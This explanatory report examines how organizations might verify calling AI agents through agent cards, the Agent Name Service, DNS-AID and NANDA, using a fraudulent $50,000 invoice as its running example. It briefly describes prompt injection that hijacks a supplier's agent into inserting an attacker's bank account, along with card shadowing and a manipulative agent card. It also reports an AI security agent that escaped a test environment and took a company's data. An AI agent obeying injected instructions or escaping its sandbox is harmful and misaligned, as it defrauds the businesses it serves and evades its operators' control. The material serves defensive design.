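# Agent registries and directories as trust anchors between organizations

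## What does a receiving organization need to know about a calling agent?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a step towards a goal, carries it out with software tools, and uses the result to plan the next step. Most agents still work inside the organization that runs them. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that in mid-2026 companies had plenty of agents but seldom deliberately connected them to one another, and that customer-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict guardrails. They expect companies' agents to interact more often with agents from other companies as suppliers, partners and customers deploy their own.

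A calling agent is an agent that contacts another organization's system and asks it to do something. The receiving organization is the one that gets the call and has to decide whether to act on it. The operator is the person or organization that runs an agent and is responsible for it. A directory, in the broad sense, is any shared record of agents that outsiders can consult. Several groups have proposed or built directories so that a receiving organization can learn something about a calling agent it has not dealt with before.

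Suppose a manufacturer has a payment agent that can send money. An agent claiming to be the invoicing agent of one of the manufacturer's real suppliers asks for $50,000. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), which proposes tying agents' names to internet domains, describes a similar scenario. In that version, the paying company's own agent is told to send the $50,000 to the agent that handles a supplier's invoices, and an attacker has set up a convincing fake at a look-alike web address.

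Before the money moves, the manufacturer needs four things settled:

- Who operates the agent? It may be the supplier, a software firm working for the supplier, or a thief.
- Is the caller the registered agent? The supplier may well have an invoicing agent on record somewhere. That helps only if this caller is that agent and not a copy of its description.
- What is it accredited for? Accreditation means a statement by a recognized third party that an operator or agent may perform, or is fit for, a certain activity. An auditor might have passed the supplier's agent for issuing invoices but not for changing bank details.
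- Is the record still true? The supplier may have retired the agent last month, sold the domain, or replaced the software that the auditor looked at.

The operator comes first because an agent itself is hard to penalize. As Reid and colleagues point out, agents' identities are transient, and neither dismissal nor liability deters them, so somebody identifiable has to answer for each one. How strictly the receiver should apply the four checks depends on the request, and it needs none of them to tell a caller the manufacturer's opening hours.

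### Keys, certificates and domain names

Most of the proposed answers rest on public-key cryptography. An operator generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one secret and shares the public one. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, since changing a single character makes the check fail. The check doesn't show who that holder is, so the thief in the example can make a key pair in a second and put a valid signature on the invoice.

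Certificates are meant to fill that gap. An organization called a certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate to state that a certain public key goes with a certain name. On the internet, the name is usually a domain name. The domain name system (DNS), a shared lookup service, translates that name into a computer's numeric address.

Browsers and operating systems come with a list of certificate authorities (CAs) whose keys they accept without further proof. A trust anchor is a party or key that the receiver accepts in this way and uses as the starting point for other proofs. Every chain of signatures ends at one. The receiving organization or its software supplier must choose the trust anchors, and cryptography can't establish which ones deserve trust.

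The receiving organization also needs to know what the CA checked before signing the certificate. For the most common type, the CA runs domain control validation, in which it asks the applicant to place a given code on the domain's website or in its DNS records. Passing this test shows that the applicant controls the domain, but not who the applicant is. Courtney and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets a valid certificate for a look-alike address, payments-supplier.example.com. CAs also sell certificates for which they check the organization itself, but these are rare on the addresses where agents answer calls.

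Cryptographic keys are better than descriptions for checking whether the caller is the registered agent. If a record the manufacturer trusts lists the supplier's public key, the manufacturer can ask the caller to prove that it holds the matching private key. An impostor that has only copied the supplier's description cannot do this. The check depends on a trustworthy record, which is difficult to get.

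### What an agent card leaves open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand tasks to another, including across organizations. By design, neither protocol covers who an agent is or whether to trust it.

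In the current version of MCP, released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request carries the name and version of the client software ("my-app", version 1.0, in the project's sample request). The client fills in these fields itself, so a receiver that wants more than this self-description must demand credentials separately. An A2A request carries the message and whatever credentials the receiving agent's declared security scheme requires, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal infrastructure for agents. A receiving organization can therefore insist on credentials, but it must still decide which issuers to accept as trust anchors.

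A2A also has the agent card, a machine-readable file in which an operator describes its agent, normally at a fixed path on the operator's website. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in the format, of which eight are compulsory: the agent's name, description, version, capabilities, skills, connection points, and default input and output formats. The signature and the field naming the organization behind the agent are optional, so a valid card can leave out who runs the agent.

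Cards are also scarce. The same researchers checked 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid cards. That count is a minimum, because a probe of this kind would miss cards on many subdomains or behind a login, but a receiver today is still unlikely to find one.

Another problem is that the card belongs to the agent that receives calls. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts A2A, says the card helps clients judge whether a remote agent suits a task. An agent that only makes calls has no obvious need for a card, and in the $50,000 case the supplier's agent is the caller.

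If the caller points to a card anyway, the manufacturer learns whatever the publisher typed about the operator in an optional field. The card is very little evidence that the caller is the registered agent, because cards are public and anyone can copy one. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes an attack called shadowing, in which a fake card imitates a trusted one and changes only the address to which work is sent.

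A signature would expose tampering with the original card. But a signed card can link to the signer's public keys, so a thief can sign a fake card and link to their own keys. Ghumare writes that signing "fixes card integrity" but "does not fix identity." A signed card becomes useful once the manufacturer has the supplier's key from another source.

An agent card does not establish accreditation either. The skills it lists are the operator's own claims, and a valid signature does not make them true. Two annotators read all 310 cards for Guirao Aguilera and colleagues and judged 28 suspicious or malicious, including one whose text urged that its agent "should be the top recommendation". They judged only the wording and did not test the agents, so their review gives no assurance about how the agents on the other 282 cards behave.

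The card's version number can help show whether the record is still accurate, but only if the operator keeps it up to date. A client that fetched the card last month gets no notice of a change.

### Finding an agent and trusting it

If the operator's own word is not enough, the receiver has to look at records that someone else keeps or checks. Writers use the names for these records loosely. *Terminology for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Farrel, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a registrar, which accepts and maintains records of those who wish to be found, but does not define a registry or an index. The differences matter to a receiver, so the terms need clear definitions.

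A registry is a directory whose keeper admits entries and holds the authoritative record of them. The manufacturer can ask that keeper what it checked before admitting the supplier's agent, and ask it to remove a fake. An index is a searchable collection of records that others publish. Its keeper may have checked nothing, in which case an entry is only as reliable as the record it came from. A naming service gives each agent a unique name and uses that name to look up an address, a key or a record. One system can combine these, as in the design by Courtney and colleagues, where a registration body publishes its records and independent companies build competing indexes from them.

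Much of the standards work concerns discovery, which Farrel and colleagues define as locating others that can do a job and learning enough to start an interaction with them. They wrote for a proposed working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Of two companion drafts, IETF's *DAWN Requirements* (2026) leaves out the registration of agents and whether an agent itself deserves trust, and IETF's *DAWN problem statement* (2026) assumes that the parties have already established trust.

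That is a reasonable way to divide up engineering work, but it gives the manufacturer little help. The caller found the manufacturer, which now needs a lookup in the other direction, from an incoming call to a record that somebody vouches for. Jimenez, Feng and colleagues (2026), who work at the telecoms company Ericsson, reach a similar view from the engineering side in *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms*. They find that discovery systems generally assume trust has been arranged elsewhere, and that where it should start remains an open problem.

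### Who has to vouch

How much of this a receiver needs to know depends on where the call comes from. Jimenez and colleagues distinguish five settings, mainly by who controls the set of agents that can be found. They do not sort the settings by who must vouch for an agent, but that mostly follows from who controls the set.

| Setting | Who controls the set of agents | Is a third party needed to vouch? |
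|---|---|---|
| Curated set | The provider of an application, which ships it with chosen agents and tools | No. The user already relies on the provider |
| Local context | An administrator, for example of a corporate network | No. The administrator knows what is installed |
| Known partner | The partner, whose domain name is usually the starting point | Not if the two have already exchanged keys or other details they can check. Otherwise yes |
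| Federated consortium | Member organizations with agreements among themselves | Yes, though the members settle in advance who it is |
| Free-form search | Nobody | Yes, for all four checks |

Reid and colleagues' broader categories suggest the same conclusion. When one organization governs every agent, trust comes from knowing where each agent came from. When several organizations share a set of rules, those rules mediate trust. In open environments, trust is "verified or absent".

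The $50,000 request is dangerous because it looks like the known-partner case. The manufacturer knows the supplier and has a contract, a bank account number on file and probably a domain name, but it doesn't know whether this caller has anything to do with that supplier. Until it finds out, the caller is a stranger from the open internet. The easiest remedy, and an old one, is to ignore any contact details the caller offers and reach the supplier through the ones in the contract.

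Phoning a supplier back works without a directory, but it works less well when the supplier is new, when its details really have changed, or when a company has thousands of small suppliers whose agents call at all hours. A directory could be worth its cost in those cases. None of the 15 mechanisms in the Ericsson survey fully serves all five settings, and agent cards serve only the known-partner setting.

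### Identity and conduct

A receiving organization needs to know more than a calling agent's identity. Courtney and colleagues separate three kinds of evidence about an agent: who it is, whether outside auditors have found it well run, and how it has behaved in past dealings, such as the payments it settled and the disputes it caused. Their registration body deals only with identity. Other parties supply the rest, and it goes out of date at different rates. An audit may be a year old, while a record of transactions can change within seconds.

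Even if the request for $50,000 does come from the supplier's own agent, it may be wrong. The agent might bill for an order that nobody placed. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes how a language model's plausible but false output, harmless enough in a chat, becomes a mistaken financial transaction once an agent acts on it.

An attacker may also have hijacked the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that gets a model to disregard its original instructions. For example, a document sent to the supplier could contain a hidden instruction for its agent to put a new bank account on every invoice. The manufacturer would then receive a request from the right agent, with the right key, on behalf of the right company, but the money would go to the attacker. An attacker who takes over the supplier's whole domain gains even more, because any list of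 approved partners that includes the supplier then helps the attacker.

A supplier can also pass a security audit and then quietly update the model behind its agent, a case that Courtney and colleagues raise alongside the look-alike domain. The certificate stays valid and the address still works, but the software is no longer what the auditor examined. Accreditation is most useful when it specifies the version it covers and the receiving organization can tell which version is calling.

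Knowing the operator still helps the manufacturer considerably, because it then has someone to recover the money from and can keep a record of good or bad dealings under that operator's name. But the manufacturer should still check the payment itself by matching the invoice to a purchase order and having a person confirm any change of bank account. Reid and colleagues recall a long-standing rule in human organizations that no single actor should both initiate and approve a consequential action. Under that rule, the manufacturer's payment agent should not be able to release $50,000 alone, however good the caller's credentials are.

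## How can an internet domain name show who operates an agent?

The manufacturer in the $50,000 case already knows its supplier's domain name from the contract, years of e-mail and every invoice, and a thief can't easily take over that domain. If a calling agent could prove that it belongs to whoever controls the domain, the manufacturer could link an unfamiliar program to a company it knows.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) attempts to supply that proof. Every agent's name in ANS contains a domain name. A registration authority (RA), which checks applicants and records their agents, verifies that the applicant controls the domain before admitting the agent.

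A recent incident shows why receiving organizations might want this. On October 30, 2026, an intruder took a large batch of data from sales software that the login company WorkOS uses internally. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that the intruder was an AI agent for security work that had escaped a researcher's test environment. WorkOS learned whose agent it was only because the researcher read the company's notice and contacted it. ANS would probably not have identified the agent, since an intruder has no reason to show a certificate. ANS helps only where the receiving organization rejects callers that don't show one.

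### From the first proposal to version 2

Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed the first version in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* in May 2025. Each name had six parts: the protocol, the agent's identifier, its main ability, its provider, its version and a free-form label, as in "a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa". An agent looking for a translator would send a name, and optionally a filter for abilities, to a central service. The service would search its registry, check the other agent's signature and certificate, and return an address.

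The provider was the weak part for a receiving organization, because nothing outside the registry determines which company called Acme may use the name "AcmeCorp". Huang and colleagues suggested that a governing authority similar to ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, should register such names. They also wanted the RA to validate the legal entity behind each applicant, which is much more work than testing control of a domain.

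GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names, developed the idea further. *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks* (Huang, 2025) dates the public test release of GoDaddy's version to November 20, 2025. Scott Courtney of GoDaddy and the four original authors wrote version 2 and issued a revised draft of it in April 2026. Courtney and colleagues cut the name to three parts: the fixed prefix "ans", a version number and a host name under the operator's domain. They removed the agent's abilities from the name, left searching to independent companies, and added a second certificate and a transparency log.

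The new name avoids the dispute over "AcmeCorp" because domain names are already unique and each has a holder. The RA also no longer has to find out who the applicant is.

Neither version is an internet standard. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. The first version has expired, and the April draft of version 2, apparently the last at the IETF, was set to expire on October 15, 2026. By then the work was moving to the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. It announced on June 23 that it intended to launch ANS as a standard, and it welcomed ANS as a project on November 10.

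The specification now consists of seven documents. The Linux Foundation calls it "formalized", but on the Agent Name Service home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the maintainers describe the documents as drafts under active development. All seven were at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0 on November 19, according to *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026) from Le Fil IA, a news digest written by AI agents. A GoDaddy employee had proposed changing their status to "Active", but the maintainers had not yet accepted this. Details may therefore still change, though the main mechanism has stayed the same since April.

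### How an operator registers an agent

Suppose the supplier owns the domain supplier.example and wants to register version 1.0.0 of its invoicing agent. The agent's name will be "ans://v1.0.0.invoices.supplier.example". In the April design, registration has five steps:

1. The supplier generates a key pair for the agent and keeps the private key. It sends the RA the host name, the version number, a display name and at least one address where the agent answers. It also sends a certificate signing request, a file that contains the public key and asks for a certificate on it.
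2. The RA runs domain control validation on supplier.example.
3. The RA obtains two certificates. A public CA signs a server certificate for the host name, unless the supplier already has one. A private CA signs an identity certificate for the full name, including the version number.
4. The RA signs a record of the registration and submits it to the transparency log, which adds it permanently.
5. The RA gives the supplier the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which the supplier publishes. One record tells other agents where to connect. Another points to the registration's entry in the log, and others contain fingerprints of the certificates.

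The server certificate is tied to the host name and stays the same through software updates, while the identity certificate changes with every version. A public CA cannot issue the identity certificate, because industry rules bar names of this form from publicly trusted server certificates. A private CA must issue it instead, and the company that operates the RA may run that CA itself.

The first step also requires operators to declare a public address when they register an agent that only makes calls, even though such an agent doesn't need one to do its work.

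According to Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, the main DNS records in the current documents now use the format of a separate project, DNS-AID, and ANS adds a single record of its own that points to the log.

### What happens when the agent calls

ANS uses mutual TLS, a variant of the encrypted connection that browsers make to websites. In mutual TLS, both sides present a certificate, whereas usually only the website does.

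When the supplier's agent connects to the manufacturer, the manufacturer's server sends its own certificate and asks for the agent's. The agent presents its identity certificate and signs part of the exchange with its private key, which a thief with only a copy of the certificate can't do. The server then checks that the certificate leads back to the root key of the ANS private CA, which is the trust anchor for the check. If everything matches, the manufacturer knows the agent's ANS name.

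The manufacturer doesn't yet know whether the registration is still active. To find out, it takes the host name and version from the certificate, looks up the DNS record that points to the log, and fetches the entry, which should show an active registration and the fingerprint of the certificate the caller has just presented. Courtney and colleagues spell out this lookup only for a caller checking the server. A server can use the same records to check a caller, and Rudra writes that under the current version a receiving system can check that a caller's registration exists, that nobody has revoked it and that the caller holds the key.

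When an agent acts for a human, a separate delegation token carries that human's permission. The manufacturer has to check this token as well as the identity certificate, because the certificate doesn't show that any person at the supplier approved the request.

Courtney and colleagues describe three tiers of checks that a client can make before it calls an agent. The middle tier depends on DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records so that forged records can be detected. An operator can publish a certificate's fingerprint in these signed records, so that a client doesn't have to rely on a CA alone. The right-hand column shows how the same records can be used to check an agent that is calling in.

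| Tier | Check on an agent before calling it | Counterpart for an incoming call |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | A recognized public CA signed the server certificate | The ANS private CA signed the identity certificate |
| Silver | Bronze, and the fingerprint matches the domain's signed DNS record | Bronze, and the identity certificate's fingerprint matches the domain's signed DNS record |
| Gold | Silver, and the log contains the registration | Silver, and the log lists this certificate under an active registration |

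For an outgoing call, Bronze is only the check any browser makes, so a site with no ANS registration can pass it.

A tier describes what the client checked. Two clients can reach different tiers with the same agent, so an operator cannot earn "Gold" as a grade and advertise it. However, if the agent's domain lacks DNSSEC, no client can get past Bronze with that agent. The RA warns the operator about the missing DNSSEC but still registers the agent.

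Under the draft, a client that can't reach the log falls back on the certificate and DNS checks and records the downgrade. That is sensible for a question about opening hours, but with $50,000 at stake the manufacturer should wait until it can reach the log. Otherwise an attacker could force it to rely on the weaker checks by blocking its access.

### What the transparency log proves

A transparency log is a public record that can only be added to, with a structure that lets outsiders detect tampering. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. ANS uses SHA-256, which produces 32-byte fingerprints. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

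In a log with eight entries, for example, the software computes a fingerprint of each entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs to get four. It repeats this to get two, then one, which is called the root. The log's operator signs the root, and the signed statement is called a checkpoint. Changing any entry would change the root.

Suppose the supplier's registration is entry 3. To prove that it is in the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof made up of three fingerprints: one for entry 4, a combined one for entries 1 and 2, and a combined one for entries 5 to 8. The manufacturer hashes entry 3 itself, combines the result with each fingerprint in that order, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. Each extra fingerprint doubles the size of the log that a proof can cover, so a log of n entries needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ fingerprints. A million entries take 20 fingerprints, or 640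 bytes, and a billion take 30, which is still less than a kilobyte.

A consistency proof uses a similar handful of fingerprints to show that the log at a newer checkpoint begins with exactly the entries it had at an older one. If the operator has deleted or rewritten any of those entries in the meantime, it can't produce a valid proof. The comparison only works if somebody saved the older checkpoint.

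The technique is common. Sigsum's designers describe their log for software signatures as central operation with distributed trust, meaning that one party runs the log and others check its work. They compare it with the existing logs for web certificates.

Both proofs establish less than one might expect:

- An inclusion proof shows that the RA made a statement. If the RA was wrong about the supplier, the log preserves the mistake faithfully.
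- A registration stays in the log after its revocation, so its inclusion proof remains valid. The receiver also has to ask for the current status. Operators can attach a receipt from the log to a file on their website so that others can check it offline, but an old receipt can't reveal a later revocation.
- There is no short proof that a later revocation is missing from a log in order of arrival. The manufacturer has to trust the log operator's signed statement of the current status, or someone who reads the whole log.
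- A dishonest operator could show one log to the manufacturer and another to the supplier, and each version would be consistent with itself.

To deal with the last problem, Courtney and colleagues propose publishing each root on a ledger that adds its own timestamp and that neither the RA nor the log's operator controls. Anyone can then compare the root they received with the published one.

### The $50,000 request

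The checks work well against crude impersonation. Someone who copies the supplier's agent card, name and even certificate will fail at the first step because they don't have the private key.

A more careful thief registers payments-supplier.example.com, the look-alike domain in the draft's scenario, and registers an agent under it. The thief controls the domain, so domain control validation succeeds. The RA obtains both certificates and seals an accurate record in the log. The thief turns on DNSSEC and publishes the fingerprints. When this agent asks the manufacturer for $50,000, it passes every check in the table up to Gold.

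These checks all worked correctly, because the caller does belong to the holder of payments-supplier.example.com. The manufacturer catches the fraud only by comparing that name with supplier.example, the domain in its contract. A program can compare the two character by character, which is more reliable than a person glancing at an e-mail address. The manufacturer has to require that the domain match the one on file, because if it accepted any caller with a Gold result, it would pay the thief.

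A new supplier is harder to verify because there is no domain on file. Under Courtney and colleagues' proposal, an applicant may offer stronger evidence by using a server certificate for which a CA has checked the organization, or by adding a Legal Entity Identifier, a worldwide code for registered organizations. But neither is required, because they deliberately keep the minimum for registration low. The required checks therefore don't solve the problem of the look-alike domain that opens their draft.

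The log gives the real supplier some help because registrations are public. The supplier, or a firm it pays, can search for names that resemble its own and warn its customers, but this works only if someone searches before a customer sends money.

Set against the four things the manufacturer needs to settle, a full check gives the following:

| What the manufacturer needs to know | What ANS shows | What it leaves open |
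|---|---|---|
| Who operates the agent? | Who controlled which domain name when the RA last tested it | The legal identity of the domain's holder |
| Is the caller the registered agent? | The caller holds the private key for that registration | Whether someone has stolen the key |
| What is it accredited for? | Nothing by itself, though an operator can link to third parties' statements | Whether those third parties deserve trust |
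| Is the record still true? | The registration's status and the version the operator declared | Which software is actually running |

The domain may also belong to someone other than the supplier. If the supplier rents its invoicing agent from a software company that registers the agent under the company's own domain, the record identifies the software company as the provider. Unless the supplier signs a statement that the software company may act on its behalf, the manufacturer knows only which platform the agent runs on.

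### A new registration for every software change

Courtney and colleagues require a new version number and a new registration whenever an agent's software or abilities change. Doing this by hand would be tedious, because even after a one-line fix a developer would have to make a new key pair, request a certificate, wait for the domain check, install the certificate and update the DNS records. The draft describes a software kit that does all of this with one command.

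An RA's capacity also limits how many agents it can serve. The draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for an RA, or 168,000 a week. If every agent changed once a week, an RA that just met the target could serve 168,000 agents. Serving more would require faster RAs or more of them.

The bigger weakness is that the rule depends on the operator's honesty. The RA records the version that the operator declares but never inspects the running program. A monitoring service compares DNS records and published files with the log, but it can't inspect the program either. A supplier that quietly replaces its model after an audit therefore keeps a valid certificate. The small burden of registering each change falls only on careful operators.

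CIO Dive, citing the Linux Foundation's announcement, reported in June that ANS would let users verify whether an agent's code has changed. The April design can't do that. Courtney and colleagues list it as future work and mention two possible tools, secure hardware that attests to what it is running and cryptographic proofs that verify facts about a program without revealing its contents.

Two version numbers can refer to the same code, so a version number is not a fingerprint of it. If version 1.0.1 turns out to be faulty, the operator re-releases the 1.0.0 code as 1.0.2. An auditor who approved 1.0.0 would have to say whether the approval extends to 1.0.2.

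GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes an earlier design in which any new version of an agent caused the previous version's certificate to be revoked immediately. The April draft lets both versions stay active and sets no date for retiring the old one. This spares operators an abrupt switch while some copies of the agent still run the old software. But an outdated version with a known flaw can keep making calls with a valid certificate until the operator revokes that certificate. A cautious receiver could look up the other versions registered for the same host and refuse all but the newest.

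### Where the private root comes from

Browsers and operating systems don't come with the root key of a private ANS authority, and the manufacturer can't check any identity certificate without it. Courtney and colleagues write that a verifier needs no relationship with the RA, which is true of contracts and accounts, but the verifier does need an authentic copy of the root key.

In the early phase, when there is one RA, their software kit installs the root, so whoever distributes the kit chooses the manufacturer's trust anchor. A tampered copy could install a false root or, as the draft warns, steal private keys. The authors reply that the kit is open to inspection, that signatures on the software make tampering easier to spot, and that the RA checks every request independently. The RA's checks protect its own records, but they don't protect a manufacturer that has installed the wrong root.

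Courtney and colleagues expect that many RAs will later operate side by side. The kit would then fetch a bundle with the roots of all compliant RAs, and a standards body would govern the RAs. A manufacturer that accepts the whole bundle relies on the least careful RA in it, a problem that public CAs have had for decades. It could instead install only the roots of RAs it has examined, but it would then have to turn away suppliers who registered elsewhere. They leave the rules for admission, fees and disputes to a later paper.

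### Revocation and changes of owner

An operator can ask the RA to revoke a registration, for instance when it retires an agent. The RA invalidates the certificates and adds the revocation to the log, and the operator deletes the DNS records. A registration should also end when the supplier sells its domain or lets it lapse, but this case is harder because nobody asks for the revocation.

Courtney and colleagues describe three ways to detect that a domain has a new holder. The RA repeats the domain check at every renewal and every new version. A monitoring service checks the public registration data for a change of holder. If a different operator tries to register an agent on a host that already has an active one, the RA must revoke the earlier registration.

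Each method has a gap. The repeated domain check catches a former owner, who can no longer place the code, but a new owner passes it easily. The next check may also be months away. The draft's sample registration, for example, runs from March to October. The public data help only if they identify the holder and the registrar keeps them up to date. The third method works only within a single RA, because each RA assigns its own identifiers to operators. If the new owner goes to another RA, the first cannot detect a conflict unless the two share information.

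A sale of the domain creates two risks for the manufacturer. The former owner still holds the agent's private key and can keep calling under the supplier's name until the RA revokes the certificate. The new owner can register an agent under a domain that the manufacturer trusts and benefit from the domain's good reputation.

In the draft's design, monitors should detect changes to DNS records within 24 hours, and a revocation should appear in the private CA's records within five minutes. Both figures are targets, not measurements of a running service.

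Even if a service met both targets, a change could go unnoticed for most of a day. The RA must then wait for reports from more than one monitor and verify them itself, so that a malicious monitor can't get competitors removed. It first suppresses the agent, a reversible step that removes it from search results. Revocation is a separate, permanent step. The five minutes start only after the decision to revoke, and they help only receivers that check the current status at every call. Because a thief with a hijacked domain needs just one payment, the manufacturer could wait a day or two before making a large transfer to any supplier whose agent or bank details have recently changed.

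### When one company runs both the RA and the log

The design divides the work so that each party can catch the others' mistakes. The log rejects any record without a valid signature from an RA. Every record also shows which RA server handled it, so auditors can trace the damage if an attacker takes over one server. Courtney and colleagues state that if any single part is compromised, the other parts can detect it. They add that this fails if the RA and the log's operator collude, and that one company may well run both.

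Such a company, or an attacker inside it, could register a false agent under supplier.example without asking the supplier. It could issue the identity certificate through its private CA and seal the record in its own log. A manufacturer that checked only the certificate and the log would not detect the false registration.

The draft offers two remedies. The first, the outside ledger with its independent timestamps, stops the company from backdating a record or removing one later, but a false registration would still receive a correct timestamp. The second is federation, in which an operator registers with an RA run by one company and has the record sealed in a log run by another. A dishonest log operator could then no longer invent registrations alone, and the RA could no longer tamper with the log. But the RA could still sign a false registration, and an honest log operator would accept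 it.

Two further safeguards address false registrations. The supplier can watch the log for entries under its own domain that it never requested. The manufacturer can compare the caller's certificate with the fingerprint in the supplier's signed DNS records. The draft forbids the RA from writing fingerprint records so that a compromised RA can't forge them.

That protection is weaker if the same company also hosts the supplier's DNS. Many small businesses buy their domain name and DNS service from one seller. If that seller also ran the RA and the log, a single break-in could defeat all three tiers. A receiving organization that depends on ANS for large payments should find out which companies are responsible for a supplier's certificate, DNS records and log entry, and count checks run by one company as a single check.

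### DNS-AID, which says where an agent is

DNS-AID is a simpler way to use domain names, with no RA and no central registry. Infoblox, a company that makes DNS software, first developed it, and the Linux Foundation launched it as a project on May 27, 2026. A domain's owner publishes a DNS record for each agent under a name with a fixed pattern, such as "_chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com", the example in Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*. The record gives the protocol, the connection port and the location of a document describing the agent's abilities. Others can look up an agent by name, search by ability, or go through a domain's list of agents. DNSSEC signatures show that the records come from that domain.

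A DNS-AID record describes an agent that others can call, and it contains nothing that an incoming caller has to prove. ANS shows which domain an agent belongs to, but the receiver still has to decide whether to trust the agent. Courtney and colleagues are right that a client can use DNS-AID to find where to connect, but they overstate what ANS does when they say a client can use it to find out whether to trust the agent.

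A DNS lookup can still help with the $50,000 request. The manufacturer can hold the request, look up the invoicing agent under supplier.example, and ask the agent at that address whether it sent the invoice. This is like phoning the supplier back, with a signed DNS record replacing the phone number in the contract. It requires no private root or log. It fails if an attacker has taken over the domain or the supplier's agent, but either attack would also undermine ANS. For a company with a few hundred known suppliers, this kind of callback might provide much of the benefit of ANS at a lower cost.

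DNSid, a direct rival to ANS, also has a narrow design, in which an agent's owner publishes one signed DNS record. The domain company Identity Digital developed DNSid and spun it out in September 2026. CircleID contrasts this design with ANS, which covers identity, verification and discovery together.

### Who runs ANS, and who uses it

A steering committee of five now directs the project. Rudra reports that three of its first members come from GoDaddy. The committee must hold an election within 12 months, and after that no company may have half or more of the seats. This cap limits GoDaddy's influence over the standard, but it doesn't determine who will run the RAs and logs that a manufacturer would rely on.

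GoDaddy sells domain names, so it stands to gain from a system in which every agent needs one. Sine (2026), the company's chief strategy and legal officer, argues for ANS in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. An operator that already has a domain can place any number of agents under it, but operators without their own domain are worse off.

Eleven organizations support the project, including Cloudflare, Salesforce and DigiCert, a large CA. AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, runs an agent directory that can now check ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder has passed the conformance tests of a separate discovery standard. These early uses suggest that the software works with other software, but they don't show that companies accept or refuse real requests based on an ANS name.

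There seems to be no public count of registered agents or lookups. The nearest figures are for the reference code, which GoDaddy posted in May 2026. By mid-June, about five weeks later, it had two stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and other developers had made two copies of it, according to Ecosyste.ms (2026). These figures measure developers' interest, not registrations. In the same month, a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that the reference code used mock cryptography for demonstration, CircleID reports. The maintainers may have replaced it since, but a receiving organization should confirm that before letting the software approve a payment.

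## How do searchable indexes and federated directories of agents work?

ANS gives each agent a name and leaves search to other companies. Several other projects start with search, collecting descriptions of agents and tools so that a program can find, for example, an agent to translate a contract. The manufacturer with the $50,000 request needs to do the reverse, starting with a caller and looking up a checked record. The caller must then prove that the record is its own.

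The main projects keep their records in different places. NANDA, which began at MIT, has an index of short pointers to longer documents stored elsewhere. AGNTCY spreads records across many organizations' servers. The MCP Registry is a central catalog, and Agentic Resource Discovery leaves each description on its publisher's website.

### NANDA's pointers and signed facts

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent's entry into a small index record and a longer document called AgentFacts. To list its invoicing agent, the supplier would write an AgentFacts document with the agent's skills, the addresses where it answers, how callers can log in, and any audit results. Issuers, such as an auditor or an industry body, sign the document as a verifiable credential, which anyone can check without contacting the issuer. The supplier puts the document on its own website or with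 an outside host.

The index then stores and signs a record containing the agent's identifier and name, the web address of the facts, and an expiry time. The record can also include a second address for the facts and the address of a routing service. A client that looks up the agent's name checks the index's signature, fetches the facts, checks the issuers' signatures, and connects to one of the listed addresses.

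The main reason for the split is the volume of changes. Raskar and colleagues expect billions or even trillions of agents, some of which move every few seconds. An index that had to record every move would soon be overloaded. With the split, the supplier edits its own document without changing the index. They estimate that this would require about one ten-thousandth as many writes as DNS. A stable address has a lifetime of one to six hours, an address in a rotating pool has 5 to 15 minutes, and an answer from a routing service has 30 to 60 seconds.

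Privacy is another reason to keep a copy of the facts at an outside host. If the manufacturer fetches them from the supplier's website, the supplier learns who is asking. Fetching the copy prevents that, though the host can then see the request.

Raskar and colleagues want index records of at most 120 bytes, but their own sample record would exceed that. Its three web addresses alone take more than 150 characters, and the type of signature they chose adds another 64 bytes. A larger record would not spoil the design, but the 120-byte limit is clearly a goal. Their speeds are also goals: lookups anywhere in the world in under a second, 10,000 updates a second for each section of the index, and revocation in under a second. They report no measurements of these, and in their summary they rate the work on fast address changes and on privacy as only partly complete.

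The index signs the pointers, so its operator could point the supplier's name to a different document. An outside host can't change the facts without invalidating the signatures, but it can serve an old version. The manufacturer therefore has to trust the index for the pointer and the issuers for the contents.

The choice of issuers matters most. Raskar and colleagues require a signature from an issuer approved by NANDA or a sector's own authority, and they let each receiver set stricter rules, such as requiring two independent audits. Yet in their sample document, Salesforce is both the provider of a translation agent and the issuer of its "verified" certification. A manufacturer that accepted this certification would learn little more than from a signed agent card.

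An issuer can withdraw a credential by adding it to a revocation list, or issue credentials that last less than five minutes. The list works only if the receiver checks it. The index record has its own expiry time, an hour in the sample, so a client that saved a wrong pointer could keep using it until the hour ends.

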